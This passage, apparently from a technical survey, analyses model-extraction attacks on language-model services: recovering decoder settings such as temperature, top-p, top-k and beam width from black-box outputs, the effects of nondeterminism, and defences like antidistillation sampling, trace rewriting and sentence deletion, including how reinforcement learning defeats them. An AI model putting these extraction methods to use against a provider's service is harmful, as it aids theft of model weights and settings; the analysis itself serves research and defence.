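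Yan and colleagues also report that training loss stayed higher on the high-temperature answers, and they take this as a sign that the data was harder to learn. But some of the difference must come from the randomness of the text, because more random text has a higher minimum loss. The student model with the higher loss was usually better at math, so an attacker who chose the dataset with the lower training loss would usually have picked the wrong one.

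### Agreement and skill

There are strong reasons to think sampling obstructs extraction. Galiano-Jiménez and colleagues found that, with one answer per prompt, students trained on samples were usually worse than those trained on beam outputs. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, plain samples were close to useless for training non-autoregressive students. Foster and colleagues proved that the slower rate of learning from a victim with random outputs is sometimes unavoidable.

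Researchers who want a faithful copy also tend to avoid randomness when they can. Hasan collected the teachers' answers at a low temperature with fixed settings to reduce variation from sampling. This makes differences between teacher and student easier to interpret, because fewer of them come from chance. But Hasan didn't train a second student on high-temperature answers, so the study doesn't show that one would have been worse.

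A counterargument is that much of the randomness is in the wording, which doesn't matter to someone extracting the model. Even wrong answers seem to do limited harm. Panigrahi and colleagues trained on all of their teachers' answers, right or wrong, and found that removing the wrong ones made no significant difference.

Neither Panigrahi and colleagues nor Yan and colleagues included a deterministic teacher. Their lowest temperatures were 0.3 and 0.6, so their experiments can't show how much better or worse greedy outputs would have been. Still, the evidence suggests that the effect of sampling depends on the attacker's goal. Sampling makes exact agreement impossible, even for a perfect copy, and makes probabilities slow to estimate. At ordinary temperatures, its effect on the copy's skill is modest and sometimes positive.

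A provider could try to change this by raising the temperature until the outputs were bad training data, but customers would receive the same outputs. In *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*, Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026) ran a small test of DeepScaleR-1.5B, a language model for mathematics, at different temperatures, sampling one answer to each of 143 competition problems. Its accuracy, averaged over three competitions, was 41.7% at a temperature of 0.75 and 28.9% at 1.0. At 1.5, it solved none of the problems.

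## Identifying the decoder, and what happens when it varies

A copy trained on sampled text learns the final distribution, so an attacker can train one without knowing which decoder produced the text. The decoder's settings matter to an attacker who wants the inner distribution or the settings themselves. Naseh and colleagues argue that well-tuned settings are worth stealing. In their example, a company compares nine settings by generating 100 paragraphs with each and paying each of 20 people $3.50 per paragraph to judge the results, for a total of $63,000.

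Their attack identifies the type of decoder and its settings from a service's outputs. Parts of it need only text, but the rest also needs some of the model's internal probabilities, which are much harder to get.

### What text alone reveals

The attacker starts by sending one prompt many times. If the outputs differ, the service is sampling, and if they never differ, it is using greedy decoding or beam search. A sampler is unlikely to return the same output every time by chance. Even if it gives every token of a 50-token output a probability of 0.99, the chance that it returns that output 20 times in a row is about 0.00004.

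To tell greedy decoding from beam search, the attacker submits the same prompt with increasing token limits. A higher limit can change earlier tokens under beam search, while under greedy decoding it only adds tokens to the end. In the toy model, both return "the" with a limit of one token, but with a limit of two, greedy decoding returns "the red" and beam search returns "a red". In one of Naseh and colleagues' tests, beam search continued "Students opened their" with "doors to the public" at a limit of four tokens and "doors for the first time" at a limit of five.

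An attacker who knows how the model ranks its tokens can also use these changes to estimate the beam width. After one step, a beam of width 2 holds only the two most likely tokens, so every longer output must start with one of them. The toy service's switch to "a", the second most likely token, shows that its beam width is at least 2. For the prompt "The ship was lost, and the", a simulated service with a beam width of 9 first answered "crew", then switched to "rest", the ninth most likely token, at a greater length. The highest rank seen is only a lower bound on the width, because a wide beam may never return its least likely candidates, so the attacker repeats the test on many prompts.

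Naseh and colleagues tested this on 1,000 simulated services, each using either greedy decoding or beam search with a width between 2 and 10. They identified the decoder type correctly every time. They report that 40 prompts were enough to estimate the beam width with high accuracy, but don't give an accuracy figure.

If the service samples, the attacker can check for top-k sampling by counting the different tokens that appear at one position. With $k = 2$, the toy service produces two different first words, two different words after "the" and two after "a". With top-p sampling at 0.8, the counts are two, three and one. A count that stays the same across prompts therefore points to top-k sampling, with $k$ equal to that count.

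Counting takes more queries when some tokens are rare. Naseh and colleagues used 700 queries to find a $k$ of 30 and 8,000 to find a $k$ of 100. When the service also used a temperature of 0.8, which makes the least likely tokens rarer, they needed 1,500 and 20,000 queries respectively.

### The temperature formula

Let $p_i$ be a token's inner probability and $f_i$ the frequency with which the service returns it. A temperature of $T$ raises every inner probability to the power $1/T$ and then divides by a total that is the same for every token. That total cancels when the attacker compares two tokens:

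$$\frac{f_i}{f_j} = \left(\frac{p_i}{p_j}\right)^{1/T} \quad\text{so}\quad T = \frac{\log(p_i/p_j)}{\log(f_i/f_j)}$$

Suppose two tokens have inner probabilities of 0.5 and 0.25, and the service returns them at a ratio of 2.69 to 1. Then the temperature is $T$ = log 2 / log 2.69 = 0.693 / 0.990, or 0.7.

The formula also works when the service truncates the distribution after applying the temperature, provided both tokens remain. Truncation rescales the probabilities of all remaining tokens by the same factor, which also cancels.

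Naseh and colleagues found 1,000 queries too few for a good estimate and 10,000 about enough, which is roughly what would be expected from sampling error. If the remaining 0.25 in the example belongs to a single third token, the standard error of the estimated temperature is about 0.06 after 1,000 samples and 0.02 after 10,000. The two tokens should also differ clearly in probability. The standard error after 10,000 samples is still about 0.05 for "the" and "a" in the toy model, whose inner probabilities differ by a factor of only 1.25.

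For GPT-2 at temperatures between 0.65 and 0.9, the average temperature estimates were all within about 0.01 of the true values, whether or not the simulated service also used top-k or top-p sampling.

### The top-p formula

Top-p sampling removes the unlikely tokens and divides the rest by $S$, the total inner probability of the tokens it kept. So $f_i = p_i / S$, and a single token is enough to find it:

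$$S = \frac{p_i}{f_i}$$

With $p = 0.8$, the toy service starts with "the" in 55.6% of runs, and the inner probability of "the" is 0.5. The formula gives 0.5 / 0.556 = 0.9. This is the combined inner probability of "the" and "a", the tokens the decoder kept, and it is higher than the setting of 0.8. The attacker could also get 0.9 by adding the inner probabilities of the tokens that appear, which Naseh and colleagues suggest doing when those probabilities are only approximate.

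They acknowledge that $S$ can differ from the setting, but reply that using $S$ instead of the setting would leave the final distribution unchanged. This is true for the prompt the attacker measured but can fail on others. If another prompt has token probabilities of 0.85, 0.1 and 0.05, a setting of 0.8 keeps only the first token, while 0.9 keeps the first two.

Ippolito, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Reverse-Engineering Decoding Strategies Given Blackbox Access to a Language Generation System*, put the setting at no more than $S$ and above $S$ minus the probability of the least likely token kept. In the toy model, the first token shows that the setting is above 0.5 and no higher than 0.9. After "the", the service uses all three colours, which requires a setting above 0.75 and so narrows the range to between 0.75 and 0.9. Further prompts would narrow it more.

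With a real vocabulary, the last token kept usually has a small probability, so $S$ overshoots only slightly. Naseh and colleagues' estimates for GPT-2 were within 0.003 of the true settings of 0.75, 0.85 and 0.9, and about 5,000 queries were enough. If the service also uses a temperature, the attacker has to estimate it first and apply it to the inner probabilities.

The hardest case is a service that applies top-k sampling and then top-p. The method assumes that top-p keeps the same share of the probability at two different steps, which is only approximately true. For a service with $k = 40$ and $p = 0.8$, it estimated $k = 35$ and $p = 0.833$. Naseh and colleagues estimate that the full attack in this case takes about 400,000 queries of five tokens each. At the time, this would have cost $0.80 with the cheapest version of GPT-3 and $40 with the most expensive.

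In a final test on 100 simulated services with random combinations of decoders, they identified every combination correctly.

### Where the inner probabilities come from

The two formulas don't work without inner probabilities, and extra queries can't replace them. A service with a temperature of 0.7 and inner probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 returns the three tokens 57%, 21% and 21% of the time. A service with a temperature of 1 whose model produces those percentages directly does the same, so the two services' outputs are indistinguishable.

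Naseh and colleagues suggest three sources for the inner probabilities, including the service itself, which may return them, as OpenAI's GPT-3 interface once did. If the service is a thin layer over a public model, the attacker can instead get them by running that model directly.

The public-model case was tested by adding a hidden one-sentence instruction to a service's prompts. The attacker sent a long story, so that the hidden sentence had little influence on the next word, and used the plain model's probabilities for the story without that sentence. The attacker estimated a temperature of 0.8 on GPT-2 as 0.793, and a top-p setting of 0.7 as 0.725. But the hidden sentence described that same story. Long instructions on another subject, or fine-tuning, would presumably change the probabilities more.

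The remaining suggestion is to extract the model first and use the copy's probabilities. This is circular if the copy learned from the service's sampled text. If the service samples at a temperature of 0.7, the copy learns probabilities of 0.57 and 0.21. The formula would compare these numbers with the same numbers measured from the service and return a temperature of 1, whatever the real setting was.

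The probabilities of the top two tokens are enough for the temperature and top-p formulas. But estimating the beam width requires the ranks of less likely tokens, and separating top-k from top-p when a service uses both requires summing the probabilities of many tokens. This contradicts Naseh and colleagues' statement that the top two probabilities are enough for the whole attack.

The researchers also tried to recover only decoder settings they had chosen themselves, on GPT-2, GPT-Neo or GPT-3, and didn't attack any live service. The near-perfect results show that the method works when the inner probabilities are right and the service uses one of the decoders on the list, but they are much weaker evidence that it would work on a commercial chatbot.

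### ChatGPT

Ippolito and colleagues' method covers only top-k and top-p sampling. It uses prompts with many roughly equally likely answers, so that a missing answer suggests truncation. When they repeatedly asked ChatGPT to roll a 20-sided die, it gave only 14 of the 20 possible results.

They estimated top-p by counting the different answers to a prompt, then adding up that many of the largest probabilities from a reference model. For ChatGPT, they used four prompts and several versions of GPT-3 as candidate references. The estimates were 0.84 from naming a month, 0.74 from naming a date in March, 0.79 from the 20-sided die and 0.86 from a 100-sided one, with an average of 0.81. They note that they couldn't check the result because OpenAI didn't publish the setting.

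There are good reasons to doubt this number. Chance is unlikely to explain the missing faces in the die estimate, because a fair die would show all 20 faces in 115 rolls about 95% of the time. But the model itself may give some faces low probability. The method also doesn't handle a service that combines top-p with a temperature below 1. The lower temperature would make rare answers rarer, and a sample of this size could miss them.

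The estimate also depends heavily on the choice of reference model. In tests on GPT-2 with known settings, the estimate was within 0.05 of the truth 93% of the time when GPT-2 was also the reference, but only 8% of the time when GPT-3 was. No GPT-3 version was exactly the model behind ChatGPT, so the uncertainty is probably at least as large as the spread from 0.74 to 0.86.

Counting tokens to find $k$ needs no reference model, and it worked better. For values of $k$ up to 500 on four open models, the average error was between 0.9 and 2.3. The share of exact answers ranged from 44% for GPT-2 XL to zero for BLOOM-3B.

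*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) presents a later test of whether a service matches a known set-up. It compares text from two open models at various settings with text from the same models at a temperature of 0.5 and no top-p truncation. The test detected changed settings more reliably than two older statistical tests. It doesn't identify the new settings, although an attacker who could run the model might try the test against a list of candidate settings.

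Asking the model about its decoder is unlikely to work. When asked for its temperature in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025), Google's Gemini Pro 1.0 replied that it had no direct access to such settings. The decoder applies the temperature after the model has computed its probabilities, so the model's only evidence of the temperature is the text already written.

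### Decoders that change between requests

All of these methods assume that the decoder stays the same while the attacker measures it. Suppose instead that the toy service flips a coin for each request, and uses greedy decoding on heads and plain sampling on tails. Its first token is then "the" 75% of the time, "a" 20% and "one" 5%. The temperature formula gives a different answer for each pair of tokens:

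| Pair | Ratio of inner probabilities | Ratio of frequencies | Temperature from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the" and "a" | 1.25 | 3.75 | 0.17 |
| "the" and "one" | 5 | 15 | 0.59 |
| "a" and "one" | 4 | 4 | 1 |

Because these temperature estimates disagree, the attacker can tell that the service doesn't use a single temperature. An attacker who guesses that it mixes greedy decoding with plain sampling can also work out the proportions. Greedy decoding never starts with "a" and plain sampling does so 40% of the time, so a rate of 20% means that the service samples on half of its requests. If the mixture had more decoders, more explanations would fit the same frequencies, and the attacker would need more prompts to choose between them.

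Training a copy requires none of this. The coin flip and the two decoders together produce one distribution, in which "the red" has a probability of 0.60, "a red" has 0.18, and the other four outputs total 0.22. Ordinary training on the service's text converges to these values, as it would for any other sampled victim. After "the", for example, the copy learns to write "red" 80% of the time, a rate that neither decoder produces alone.

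The lowest possible loss for this service is about 1.23 nats, compared with 1.61 under plain sampling and zero under greedy decoding. Mixing some greedy outputs into the sampled ones therefore makes the service's text more predictable, even though it makes the decoder harder to identify.

An attacker who knows only the mixture can't tell which output is most likely under the inner distribution. Beam search on a perfect copy of the plainly sampled service returns that output, "a red". On a perfect copy of the mixed service, it returns "the red", because the greedy half of the data has made that output more common.

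Ippolito and colleagues mention that a real service may use different decoders for different prompts, test two decoders on different groups of users, or change its settings over time. If the choice depends on something visible, such as whether the prompt asks for a story, a copy can learn the rule along with the task. If it depends on the account or the date, an attacker who pools the data trains the copy on a mixture of the decoders' outputs. If it depends on a secret key, the copy can only learn the average, as with the sampler whose seed comes from the prompt.

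The way a provider runs its service can also mislead an attacker about the decoder. Ippolito and colleagues point out that a service may store its answers or reuse its random seeds, which makes a sampler look deterministic when someone repeats a prompt. A service might also send each request to one of several servers that run different models. If every server decodes greedily, the attacker sees at most one answer per server and may conclude that the service uses top-k sampling.

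### Random replacement as a defence

Naseh and colleagues propose a defence that adds variation inside each output. At every step, with a probability of 0.1, the service replaces the token it has chosen with a random one. To limit the damage to the text, it can draw the replacement from the most likely tokens. They tested this on GPT-2-style text completion with 150 story prompts and measured the damage as a rise in perplexity.

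| True setting | Estimate under the defence | Perplexity without the defence | Perplexity with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0.9 | 1.07 | 36.7 | 36.7 |
| Temperature 0.8 | 0.92 | 25.6 | 26.4 |
| Temperature 0.7 | 0.79 | 18.0 | 19.7 |
| Top-p 0.9 | 0.99 | 26.4 | 28.6 |
| Top-p 0.8 | 0.90 | 19.7 | 21.0 |
| Top-p 0.7 | 0.79 | 16.2 | 17.2 |

The defence made every estimate too high, by 0.09 to 0.17. But an error that always goes in the same direction is easy to correct once the attacker knows about it. In the example with inner probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, replacing a tenth of the tokens with an even choice among the three makes a temperature of 0.7 look like 0.78. An attacker who knows the replacement rule can subtract a thirtieth of all outputs from each token's count and recover 0.7.

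Perplexity rose by between 0.2% and 9%, which Naseh and colleagues consider minor. Perplexity is probably a poor measure of the harm to text outside fiction. A 100-token answer would contain ten replacements on average, though some would happen to restore the same token. Replacing an adjective rarely spoils a story, but a single changed digit makes a calculation wrong and may barely affect perplexity.

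The defence was meant to protect the settings and gives the model itself little protection. A copy trained on the altered text would learn the altered distribution, but the attacker could remove many of the unlikely words by lowering the copy's temperature.

### Different outputs at temperature zero

Providers also vary their outputs unintentionally, even at a temperature of zero. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), researchers at Thinking Machines Lab sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen3 model 1,000 times at this setting. They got 80 different answers of 1,000 tokens each, and the most common one appeared 78 times.

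All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave "New York City".

This variation affects a copy's agreement with the victim much more than it affects learning. Two runs of the victim would produce the same full answer less than 8% of the time, so even a perfect copy would usually fail an exact-match test. But 80 possible answers have an entropy of at most 4.4 nats. Over 1,000 tokens, this raises the lowest possible loss by less than 0.005 nats per token, so each token is still almost completely predictable from the ones before it.

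The cause is the rounding described earlier, which varies with batch size. The researchers rewrote the main calculations to add numbers in the same order for any batch size, and all 1,000 answers became identical.

This made the service slower. In a speed test with a smaller model, the time to produce 1,000 short outputs rose from 26 to 42 seconds. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), the developers of SGLang, an open-source system for running language models, later reduced the slowdown from about 62% to 34%. Another project, LLM-42, checks only the requests that need repeatable output, so the slowdown depends on the number of those requests. A provider worried about extraction has little reason to accept any of these slowdowns.

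Even the rewritten calculations guarantee identical results only on fixed hardware and software. *DiFR* (2025) notes that real services often use several types of GPU and different versions of the code. In mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some parts of the network, the choice of parts can also depend on the other requests in the batch. Setting a random seed doesn't help because the seed controls the random draws and not the arithmetic, as *The Token Not Taken* explains. According to *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), the same small errors also shift the probabilities at higher temperatures, although an attacker would struggle to distinguish them from the ordinary randomness of sampling.

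Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, measured how common the problem is by giving five models eight sets of multiple-choice questions, ten times each, at temperature zero with a fixed seed. The table shows results for three of the models on three of the sets. In each cell, the first number is the percentage of questions for which all ten outputs were identical, and the second is the percentage for which all ten gave the same final answer.

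| Questions | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation puzzles | 46 / 96 | 46 / 100 | 64 / 98 |
| Professional accounting | 77 / 91 | 5 / 67 | 0 / 70 |
| College mathematics | 76 / 89 | 0 / 50 | 0 / 25 |

Requiring ten identical outputs is strict. If each run had a 7.5% chance of differing from the usual text, only 46% of questions would pass. But the mathematics results are poor even when only final answers are compared, since GPT-4o changed its answer at least once on half of the questions. Longer outputs were less stable, probably because they contain more places where two tokens have nearly equal probabilities, and one different token early in a solution can change everything after it.

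These models are old now, and Atil and colleagues could only guess at what the hosted services were doing. But when they ran the smaller Llama 3 8B on their own GPUs without the usual speed optimizations, its outputs were repeatable. The hosted version had not produced ten identical outputs for any college mathematics question.

An attacker who collects solutions to hard math problems at temperature zero should therefore expect some answers to depend partly on chance. The victim model is much closer to deterministic for short or easy outputs.

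The variation also makes it harder to test for sampling, because a greedy service that returns 80 different answers looks like a sampler. Requesting shorter outputs avoids this problem. If Thinking Machines Lab had asked for only 100 tokens, all 1,000 answers would have matched, whereas a plain sampler would very probably have produced different answers well before that point.

### Settings that users can control

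If a service lets users choose the temperature, an attacker has less to infer, because they can set it to 1 and sample from the inner distribution, altered only by any hidden truncation.

Which settings users can change depends on the service and the model. *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (2025), a guide for researchers, says that most popular chat websites don't let users change them, while APIs often do. *Synthetic Consumer Insight Generation with Large Language Models* (2026) used an OpenAI model that accepted temperatures from 0 to 2. It cites documentation that advises changing temperature or top-p, but not both. Gemini Pro 1.0 accepted the same temperature range, with a default of 1.

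*Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) reports that GPT-5 doesn't let users set the temperature, which matches the complaints on OpenAI's forum. The researchers therefore ran the same task three times to see how much the results varied. The text could differ between runs, but the success rate was close to 96% each time, and for 33 of the 43 requirements the model produced the same number of valid test cases in every run.

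These are users' and researchers' accounts of particular models, several of them no longer new. Establishing what OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or other providers allow in late 2026 would require each provider's current documentation.

An attacker can partly determine whether a service supports a decoding setting by including it in a request and seeing whether the service rejects it. But a service may accept a setting without applying it. When Naseh and colleagues gave GPT-3 both a temperature and a top-p value, the service accepted both and applied only the temperature.

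## Decoding designed to spoil the copy's training data

A provider can choose outputs because they make bad training data for a copy. This usually requires a stand-in model, which the provider uses in place of the attacker's unknown model to estimate how each possible output would affect a copy. Randomly varying decoder settings or replacing random words doesn't target the copy in this way, and the copy learns the average of the outputs it is trained on.

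### Choosing among translations

Wallace and colleagues designed an early defence of this kind for translation. The defence looks for a translation that is nearly as good as the victim's usual one but has a gradient that pushes a copy's parameters in a different direction. For each sentence, the service takes four steps:

1. It produces its usual translation and 100 alternatives, 20 each from beam search, a more varied form of beam search, plain sampling, top-k sampling and top-p sampling.
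2. It discards alternatives whose BLEU score against the usual translation falls below a threshold.
3. It computes the gradient of each remaining alternative on the stand-ins, which are ten saved versions of a Transformer from different stages of training.
4. It returns the alternative whose gradient makes the largest angle with that of the usual translation.

If the angle is 60 degrees, a training step of a given size moves the copy half as far in the original direction, and at 90 degrees it makes no progress in that direction. The service keeps its usual translation if no alternative passes the threshold, or if the largest angle is smaller than average.

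In one example, the usual translation is "other places in the country had similar rooms". One alternative replaces "places" with "sites", which is harmless. Another begins with "another place", which wrongly makes the subject singular.

In one setting, the victim's BLEU fell from 34.6 to 33.8 and the copy's from 34.5 to 32.7. The victim's lead therefore grew from 0.1 to 1.1 points, whereas offering a worse translation system would lower both scores equally. The copy's overlap with the victim fell much further, from 69.7 to 63.9, 57.8 and 53.5 with thresholds of 90, 80 and 70. The last two are below the 62.1 overlap between two independently trained models.

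The defence also made the copy less useful for finding inputs that fool the victim. Without the defence, 38% of the nonsense inputs designed using the copy also fooled the victim, compared with 27% at a threshold of 70.

These tests favoured the defence, because the copy had the same architecture and source sentences as the victim, and the stand-ins were Transformers too. Wallace and colleagues didn't test the defence on a convolutional copy. The defence also requires the service to generate 100 translations and compute their gradients for every request, and it gives users slightly worse translations.

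### Why the output need not be random

Some of the 100 alternatives come from random sampling, but the defence would still work if the service stored its choice and returned the same translation every time.

If the toy service always replaces "a red" with "the red", every training example for this prompt pushes the copy in the same direction, as with any deterministic victim. Here that direction is away from "a", and repeating the prompt only makes the copy more likely to produce the substitute.

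The damage to the copy is also limited, because a copy that learned every altered translation perfectly would score 33.8, the same as the defended victim. The actual copy scored 32.7, so it must have learned them imperfectly. This is probably because the choice between two similar translations depends on the gradients of ten hidden models and follows no simple rule that a copy could find in the source sentence. More data might therefore close some of the 1.1-point gap.

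### Antidistillation sampling

Reasoning models write out their working, called a reasoning trace, before the final answer, so a provider can spoil the trace as training data and still give the user the right answer. Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025) do this one token at a time in *Antidistillation Sampling*.

The method starts with a stand-in that has parameters $\theta$ and a loss $\ell(\theta)$ on some task, such as solving mathematics problems. If the stand-in trains on a token $x$ with a small step size $\eta$, its loss on the task changes by

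$$\Delta(x) = \ell\big(\theta + \eta \nabla \log p(x;\theta)\big) - \ell(\theta)$$

where $p(x;\theta)$ is the stand-in's probability for $x$ given the text so far. A positive value means that training on $x$ would make the stand-in worse at the task.

Computing this directly would take a separate training step and a full evaluation for every token in the vocabulary, each time the victim writes a word. For small steps, though, $\Delta(x)$ is proportional to the inner product of two gradients, one for the token and one for the task loss. The provider can therefore swap their roles. It computes the task gradient $g = \nabla \ell(\theta)$ once, makes a second version of the stand-in by moving a small distance $\epsilon$ along $g$, and compares the two versions:

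$$\hat\Delta(x) = \frac{\log p(x;\theta + \epsilon g) - \log p(x;\theta)}{\epsilon}$$

Moving along $g$ makes the stand-in worse at the task. A token therefore scores highly if the worsened stand-in assigns it a higher probability than the original stand-in does. Running each version once gives the scores of all possible next tokens.

The service then draws its next token with probability

$$P(x) \propto \exp\left(\frac{\log p_V(x)}{\tau} + \lambda \hat\Delta(x)\right)$$

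where $p_V$ is the victim's inner distribution and $\tau$ is the temperature. Savani and colleagues call the added term a penalty, but it raises the probability of tokens that would harm a copy. Its strength $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between protection and the victim's own accuracy.

In the toy model at a temperature of 1, suppose $\lambda\hat\Delta$ is 1 for "one" and 0 for "the" and "a". This multiplies the weight of "one" by $e$, about 2.72, and raises its probability from 10% to 23%. Doubling $\lambda$ raises it to 45%.

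#### Results and costs

Savani and colleagues tested the method on GSM8K and on MATH, a harder set of competition problems. The victim was a seven-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had made by distillation. The stand-in was Qwen2.5-3B, and the actual copy was Llama-3.2-3B, from a different model family.

The victim could still answer 70% of problems correctly while producing traces that made the copy less accurate than it was before training. When Savani and colleagues spoiled the traces only by raising the temperature, the victim's accuracy had to fall to 20% for the same effect. Choosing harmful tokens therefore spoils the traces with a much smaller loss of accuracy than adding ordinary randomness, even when the stand-in differs from the copy.

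But 70% accuracy is a large drop for users, since later studies measured the same victim at about 89% on GSM8K without a defence. The traces can also become unreadable. In one example from a setting with about 71% accuracy, the model's response to a question about a painter's sales included the word "fiber" several times and a refusal to help with sales calculations, followed by a correct solution.

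### Three successors

Three methods from 2026 try to protect the same DeepSeek model without such visible damage.

#### Rewriting the trace

In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) let the victim finish its answer, then had a second language model rewrite the reasoning. They used another model to propose instructions for the rewriter and kept the one that most reduced the accuracy of three stand-in models from the Qwen and Gemma families. The chosen instruction was to use obscure, formal and densely technical language.

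The table shows accuracy on GSM8K before and after rewriting. The copy was Llama-3.2-3B, so it came from a different family than the stand-ins.

| Victim's parameters | Rewriter's parameters | Victim's accuracy | Copy's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 120 billion | 88.8 → 91.6 | 57.7 → 8.6 |
| 7 billion | 20 billion | 88.8 → 89.3 | 57.7 → 23.6 |
| 7 billion | 7 billion | 88.8 → 88.1 | 57.7 → 30.2 |
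| 120 billion | 120 billion | 93.5 → 93.3 | 54.5 → 19.9 |

In the first row, the victim improves because a much larger model corrects its mistakes, but a provider whose best model is the victim has no larger model to use. The other rows are more realistic, and in them the copy's performance still drops sharply while the victim's barely changes.

A copy trained on final answers alone scored 5.2%, close to the 8.6% in the first row. The strongest rewriting therefore protected the victim about as well as hiding the working, while still letting users read a version of it.

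The difficult vocabulary doesn't explain the effect by itself. When Ma and colleagues prompted the victim model to write in a similar style from the start, the copy's accuracy stayed within three points of its accuracy when trained on ordinary traces. Automatically paraphrasing the rewritten traces made the copy worse, as did weighting their informative steps more heavily.

A language model rated the quality of the rewritten traces at 3.83 out of 5, compared with 4.01 for the originals and 2.71 for antidistillation sampling. The loss in quality for users is probably larger than these scores indicate. The winning instruction was meant to make the text unclear to non-specialists, and a language model reads technical prose more easily than someone who needs help with school mathematics.

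#### Removing important sentences

Hartman, Choraria and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, argue that a defence also has to be hard to detect, because attackers can discard or replace traces that look damaged. When they ran antidistillation sampling on MATH, 41% of the tokens in the traces were repetition, compared with almost none in ordinary traces.

One method deletes up to $k$ sentences from a finished trace. It chooses sentences that the victim's later reasoning draws on heavily, starting with expressions of doubt, plans and checks. It doesn't need a stand-in for the copy, so there is no risk of choosing one that is unlike the real copy.

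The method doesn't change the final answer, so the victim's accuracy stays the same, but users get a worse explanation. On MATH, removing up to ten sentences shortened the traces by 22% and lowered the quality score a language model gave them from 4.62 to 4.05. Removing up to 30 lowered it to 2.56. GSM8K traces are shorter, and their score fell further, from 4.89 to 3.12 with up to ten sentences removed and to 1.06 with up to 30.

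On MATH, copies made from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 3 1B became less accurate as deletions increased. Deleting random sentences from the Llama copy's training traces did much less harm. The method didn't measurably affect a smaller Llama copy on MATH, or any of the copies on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects.

Hartman and colleagues then simulated an attacker who asks each question four times and keeps the longest correct answer. This raised the Gemma copy's accuracy on MATH from 7.9% to 11.0% against antidistillation sampling, but left it at 11.9% against sentence deletion. Sentence deletion was more robust to repeated queries, but the copy still scored slightly lower under antidistillation sampling. That comparison is uneven because antidistillation sampling had reduced the victim's accuracy to 37%, compared with 56% under sentence deletion.

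They also prove a limit on how much the deletions change the statistics of the text. Under their assumptions, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from ordinary traces is at most $km\log(1/\gamma)$, where $m$ is the number of previous tokens that affect the next one and $\gamma$ is the smallest probability the model gives any token. With $k = 10$ deletions, $m = 1{,}000$ and $\gamma = 0.00001$, this is about 115,000 nats. A far smaller divergence would be enough to expose the edits, so the bound does little to show that they would be hard to detect in real models.

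#### Training the defence in advance

In *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation*, Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) train a small adapter that adds a correction to the victim's raw scores (logits), and they leave the rest of the model unchanged. This avoids running a stand-in for every token.

During the adapter's training, a temporary update makes a stand-in model worse at predicting the victim's traces. The adapter learns to shift probability towards the tokens that this worsened stand-in ranks highest. Two other loss terms keep the adjusted predictions close to the victim's ordinary ones. The provider can then scale the correction between zero and full strength.

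Generating a batch of answers took 25.8 seconds without a defence, 31.5 seconds with the adapter and 89.2 seconds with antidistillation sampling, which also used almost twice as much memory at its peak.

The stand-in was Qwen2.5-1.5B and the copy was Llama-3.2-3B. The table compares the two defences on GSM8K at settings that left the victim about equally accurate. The last two columns show the results when the attacker first discards the 20% of traces to which the copy's base model assigns the lowest probability.

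| Victim's accuracy, adapter / sampling | Copy, adapter | Copy, sampling | Filtered copy, adapter | Filtered copy, sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 89.7 / 89.7 | 55.5 | 61.0 | 56.4 | 59.6 |
| 83.5 / 84.0 | 50.8 | 55.7 | 54.0 | 56.7 |
| 79.2 / 78.9 | 47.3 | 50.4 | 51.8 | 50.0 |
| 65.1 / 64.8 | 34.2 | 38.6 | 44.6 | 41.3 |

The adapter protects the victim better at every setting without filtering, but only at the two milder settings after filtering. At the adapter's strongest setting, filtering recovers about ten points for the copy.

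The mildest setting may provide hardly any protection. In Ma and colleagues' experiments, the same base model reached 57.7% after training on the same victim's ordinary traces, about two points above the 55.5% it reached here. The comparison is rough because the training data and test questions differed. A clear drop in the copy's accuracy seems to require lowering the victim's accuracy to around 80% or less, which few paying customers would accept.

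Dao and colleagues also checked the reasoning in 50 traces from each defence at similar victim accuracy. They judged 36 of the adapter's traces fully valid, compared with 31 from antidistillation sampling, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The victim may have made some of the errors even without a defence, but a user who relies on the reasoning would often be misled under either one.

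The protection also worked when the copy was a Gemma model. The evidence on stand-ins is narrower, because Dao and colleagues tested stand-ins of different sizes but only ones that share the victim's vocabulary.

These papers' results can't be combined into one ranking because the papers used antidistillation sampling at very different strengths. With this defense, the victim model's accuracy on GSM8K was at most 39% in Hartman and colleagues' tests and at least 65% in Dao and colleagues'.

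### After reinforcement learning

Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, point out that earlier studies measured the copy immediately after it was trained on the victim's text. A capable attacker would probably train it further by reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at problems with checkable answers and training raises the probability of the correct attempts.

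When both methods used the same training questions, reinforcement learning alone beat distillation alone for almost every model, and distillation followed by reinforcement learning was better than either. An attacker who wants the best possible model therefore has a reason to use both, even if the victim has no defence.

Antidistillation sampling reduced the victim's accuracy by 10%, 30% and 86% of its original value at the three strengths tested. The victim was a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and the copy was the 0.5-billion-parameter version.

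The defence lowered the copy's accuracy immediately after distillation, as in the earlier work. After reinforcement learning, the copies from the two milder settings were almost as accurate as one trained on undefended traces and more accurate than a model trained by reinforcement learning alone. The attacker had therefore still gained from the victim's text. A gap remained at the strongest setting. Javaheri and colleagues attribute this gap to the victim having become a very bad teacher, and they doubt that a provider would accept even the 10% loss.

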